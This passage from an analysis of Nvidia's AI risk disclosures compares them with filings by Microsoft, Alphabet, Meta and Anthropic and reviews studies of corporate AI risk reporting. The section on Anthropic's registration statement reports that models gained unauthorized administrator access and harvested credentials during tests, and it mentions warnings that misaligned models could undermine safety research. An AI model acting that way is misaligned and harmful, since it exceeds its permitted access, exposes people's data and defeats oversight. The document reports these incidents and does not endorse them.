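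Other courts have been less receptive to such claims. In 2017 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, considered a warning by the medical device maker Globus that losing a distributor could reduce sales. Globus had already dropped a distributor, but the court found the warning wasn't misleading because investors had not shown that sales had suffered by the time of the warning. Courts therefore disagree about whether a risk materializes when the triggering event occurs or only when the company suffers the damage. The Supreme Court also limited such claims in *Macquarie* (2024), ruling that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule. They must show that an omission made something the company did say misleading.

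### The copyright clause under this test

Nvidia added the copyright clause in February 2024, shortly before the authors sued, and has kept it conditional since: the company "may" suffer harm "if" it offers AI solutions that infringe copyright.

An investor could argue that this was a half-truth by February 2025. Authors and a video maker had already sued, so there was controversy and Nvidia was paying lawyers. If the alleged messages about Anna's Archive are genuine, some employees also knew about a risk that the public didn't know about. Nvidia had shown in the regulatory risk factor that it could write "resulted in" when a harm had occurred. In August 2026 it told investors, much as Alphabet had, that there were no material changes apart from the risk factors it reprinted.

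Nvidia has strong replies. The clause concerns products that infringe, and no court has found that Nvidia's do. The main lawsuits were public, whereas Google had kept its software flaw secret. In the same 10-K, Nvidia tells investors that it "currently" faces legal proceedings and claims involving intellectual property, so a reader of the whole document would know that such claims exist. Nvidia can also argue that the cases are too small to matter given its profits.

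The investor's case is probably weaker than the cases against Alphabet and Facebook because the lawsuits against Nvidia are public. It would be strongest if internal documents showed that executives knew of large-scale piracy and expected serious losses while the risk factor kept its conditional wording. Investors would still have to prove intent or recklessness and show that the misleading statement caused their losses. No court appears to have ruled on whether the clause is misleading, and Berliner's suit, as reported, is about how Nvidia's leaders ran the company.

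## How other companies' disclosures compare

Microsoft warns about AI in some of the same words as Nvidia, but also says that some of the problems have already happened. In its 10-K for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft writes that "we have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" unintended consequences from its AI and unforeseen uses of it. Alphabet gives the subject one sentence in the passage closest to Nvidia's.

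Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote far more than Nvidia. It published the registration statement (Form S-1) for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. The whole document is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The table compares the companies' passages on harm from AI, not their whole filings.

| Filing | Where AI harm appears | Misuse by others | Past incidents | Catastrophic harm |
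|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal 2026 10-K | Its own risk factor | Only in the regulatory risk factor | None | No |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2026 10-K | Its own risk factor | Yes, by customers and partners | Yes, without examples | No |
| Alphabet, 2025 10-K | One sentence in a risk factor on new investments | No | None | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 S-1 | Several passages | Yes, including cyberattacks and weapons | Yes, with details | Yes |

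### Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Microsoft explains in more detail than Nvidia how an AI product might go wrong. Microsoft warns that its models and training methods may be flawed, its datasets may be biased, and users may come to depend on AI companions in a harmful way. Nvidia covers all of these risks with the phrase "unintended consequences".

Microsoft also warns that customers control its AI products in their own environments and may "deploy them in high-risk scenarios or utilize them inappropriately". It says this could lead to legal claims or enforcement against Microsoft itself. Nvidia, by contrast, is concerned that misuse could lead governments to restrict its chips, which would reduce its sales.

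The companies' products explain much of this. If Microsoft's Copilot chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the user sees Microsoft's name on the screen. A chip maker often doesn't know what its customers are running, and few of their users know who made the chips. Meta falls somewhere in between because it has released models that anyone can download. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) quotes Meta's warning that it may lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. Nvidia similarly said in August 2026 that it has no physical control of its products after sale.

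Distance from the user can't be the whole explanation, though. Alphabet offers the Gemini chatbot directly to the public, yet it writes only one very general sentence, warning that new products, "including those that use AI", raise ethical, legal and other challenges that could harm its brands and reduce demand. Nvidia spends ten sentences on the subject. Nvidia's lawyers may just prefer separate headings more than Alphabet's do, so the length of a warning is a poor measure of the danger.

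Nvidia offers its own AI models, and authors had been suing it over them for almost two years when it filed its fiscal 2026 report, so its business doesn't explain the conditional wording either. It could have written, as Microsoft did, that some controversies had already occurred, without conceding that any claim was justified. Meta has told investors about lawsuits over its alleged use of copyright-protected content.

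Microsoft's wording probably also gives it some protection against the kind of claim that Alphabet and Facebook faced, because it doesn't present the risk as purely hypothetical. But investors still learn little from it, because Microsoft gives no example or number, and the wording could refer to a few embarrassing chatbot answers or something much worse.

Microsoft cites the EU AI Act as a law that may raise its costs or affect the models it can offer in Europe, while Nvidia's paragraph names only the Code of Practice. Microsoft adds that governments may restrict cross-border access to advanced AI models for safety, cybersecurity or national security reasons. Nvidia already faces restrictions of this kind on its chips.

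### Borrowed wording

Some of Nvidia's phrases also appear in Microsoft's filings. Microsoft wrote in its *Risk Factors* for fiscal 2025 that AI presents risks and challenges "that could affect its adoption, and therefore our business". Nvidia makes the same point and also ends it with "and therefore our business". Microsoft dropped that sentence in fiscal 2026, but the two companies still share other wording. Both write about AI solutions that they "enable or offer" and about "unintended consequences". Both also list human rights, privacy, employment and other social, economic or political issues, in that order.

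The shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Nvidia used "enable or offer" in March 2022 and added the list in February 2023, before either of these Microsoft filings, so the filings don't show which company wrote the phrases first. However, Microsoft and the business software company Salesforce appear to have used similar language in 2018 and 2019, which would mean Nvidia borrowed it. Lawyers often draft from other companies' filings, which are public and have already survived some scrutiny.

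If Nvidia did borrow the wording, it is weaker evidence of the company's thinking. "Enable" could be read as a deliberate admission that chips contribute to what customers do with them. It also fits a software company whose customers build AI applications on its platform, so Nvidia's lawyers may have kept the word without thinking much about chips. Nvidia still gave investors the warning, but the details specific to Nvidia, such as its "Trustworthy AI" processes, are better evidence of what its staff were considering.

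### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic tells investors that some people, including some inside the company, are concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says some dangers already exist. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also says its safeguards are incomplete and people have got around them.

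Anthropic's filing also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

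Anthropic also relies on its own models to write a large and growing share of its code and to do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company warns that misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into later models. Nvidia names no specific danger from its internal use of AI.

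Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. It doesn't estimate the amount, but Nvidia gives shareholders no comparable indication of how large a loss could be. Anthropic's filing also describes events that could cause the loss of public confidence that Nvidia warns about.

Part of the contrast comes from the law on share offerings. The statutory safe harbor for forecasts does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO, so Anthropic must rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Investors can also sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement without proving it intended to mislead. A company going public therefore has an even stronger motive than Nvidia to list every risk it can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of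 risks are common in such filings. Anthropic's list is still exceptionally long. Mills puts its risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

Despite the length of Anthropic's disclosure, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. He is right about the passive voice. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", which leaves open whether its directors share them.

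Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Nvidia's paragraph has the same gap, and even a perfect description of every risk to shareholders would not fill it.

Anthropic also describes a kind of reputational harm that Nvidia leaves out. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or avoid its products. Nvidia's paragraph is about the harm from too little responsibility, but Anthropic may lose business because it limited what a customer could do. A chip maker that tried to police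 its customers could run into the same problem.

OpenAI may soon provide another comparison. It filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but it does not appear to have published its risk factors yet.

### How common these warnings have become

Nvidia began warning about AI before most American companies did. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". They counted a company as mentioning AI risk if one of the terms appeared in its Risk Factors section. The share of companies that met this test rose from 4% for reporting year 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

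In 2020, about three times as many companies mentioned AI in the description of their business as in their risk factors. By 2024, more companies mentioned it in their risk factors (43%) than in the business section (nearly 25%). About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the business section. Some were probably worried about hackers or competitors with better AI, while others may have mentioned it because other companies did.

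A single matching word is enough for a company to be counted. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that weren't about AI, but a sentence about AI doesn't necessarily describe a risk. When they later read 495 sentences from the risk sections closely, they discarded 51 as headings or vague remarks. The 43% is therefore a fairly good measure of how many companies bring up AI as a risk, but it doesn't separate passing references from paragraphs like Nvidia's.

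For the close reading, the researchers chose 50 companies, including Nvidia and nine other large technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. The technology firms often attributed societal harm to third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. Nvidia only partly fits this description, since it warns about its own solutions and says that its policies could fail, though always in hypothetical terms.

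The researchers also found boilerplate in every group of companies. They acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure it, so their conclusion that many disclosures are generic is a judgment based on reading 50 companies' filings. We can't tell from it what percentage of companies use boilerplate.

They found no disclosures about AI displacing workers, harming the environment or having dangerous capabilities. Nvidia had mentioned employment as a possible source of controversy since February 2023, so they presumably either didn't count such a brief reference or classified it as a reputational risk. Since then, Microsoft has told investors that AI has raised its energy use and emissions, and Anthropic has written about dangerous capabilities at length.

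The Conference Board, a business research group, looked only at the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It reported in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* that the share of these companies flagging AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, based on 10-Ks available by 15 August 2025.

The gap between 72% and 43% is probably due mainly to the choice of companies. The Maastricht sample includes small banks, investment funds and drug developers, which may have less to do with AI and fewer lawyers to write about it. The Maastricht figure for reporting year 2024 comes mostly from filings made in early 2025, so the comparable Conference Board figure is the one for 2025. The Conference Board announced its results without saying how it decided what counted as a "material risk", so the definitions may differ as well.

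The two studies differ on which risk companies disclose most often. The Conference Board puts reputational risk first, at 38% of companies, while the Maastricht researchers found that legal risk was the most common. They probably sorted similar sentences differently. The Conference Board counts failed AI projects and errors in consumer products as reputational risks if the company warns that they could damage its name. In the Maastricht scheme, such a warning could fall under technical failure or competition. Nvidia names both reputational harm and liability in its heading, so its paragraph is typical by either ranking.

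Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want the SEC to write specific rules on AI disclosure, like those it adopted for cybersecurity in 2023. Earlier studies they review found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. The SEC's current chairman wants shorter risk sections, so new rules on AI seem unlikely for now.

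### Whether changes in wording matter to investors

Even standard text can be informative when a company changes it. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier, and scored how similar the texts were. Companies that changed their reports the most had lower share returns over the following months than companies that changed them little. Changes to the risk factors were among the most informative. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors hadn't compared the new text with the old.

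This is a reason to read earlier versions of Nvidia's paragraph as well as the latest, but it doesn't show what an investor should conclude from a particular edit. The researchers scored much longer texts, and Nvidia's paragraph is such a small part of its filing that even a complete rewrite would hardly affect the score. An average over thousands of companies also allows for many exceptions. Nvidia made its largest additions to the paragraph between February 2023 and February 2024, and its share price roughly doubled over the following year.
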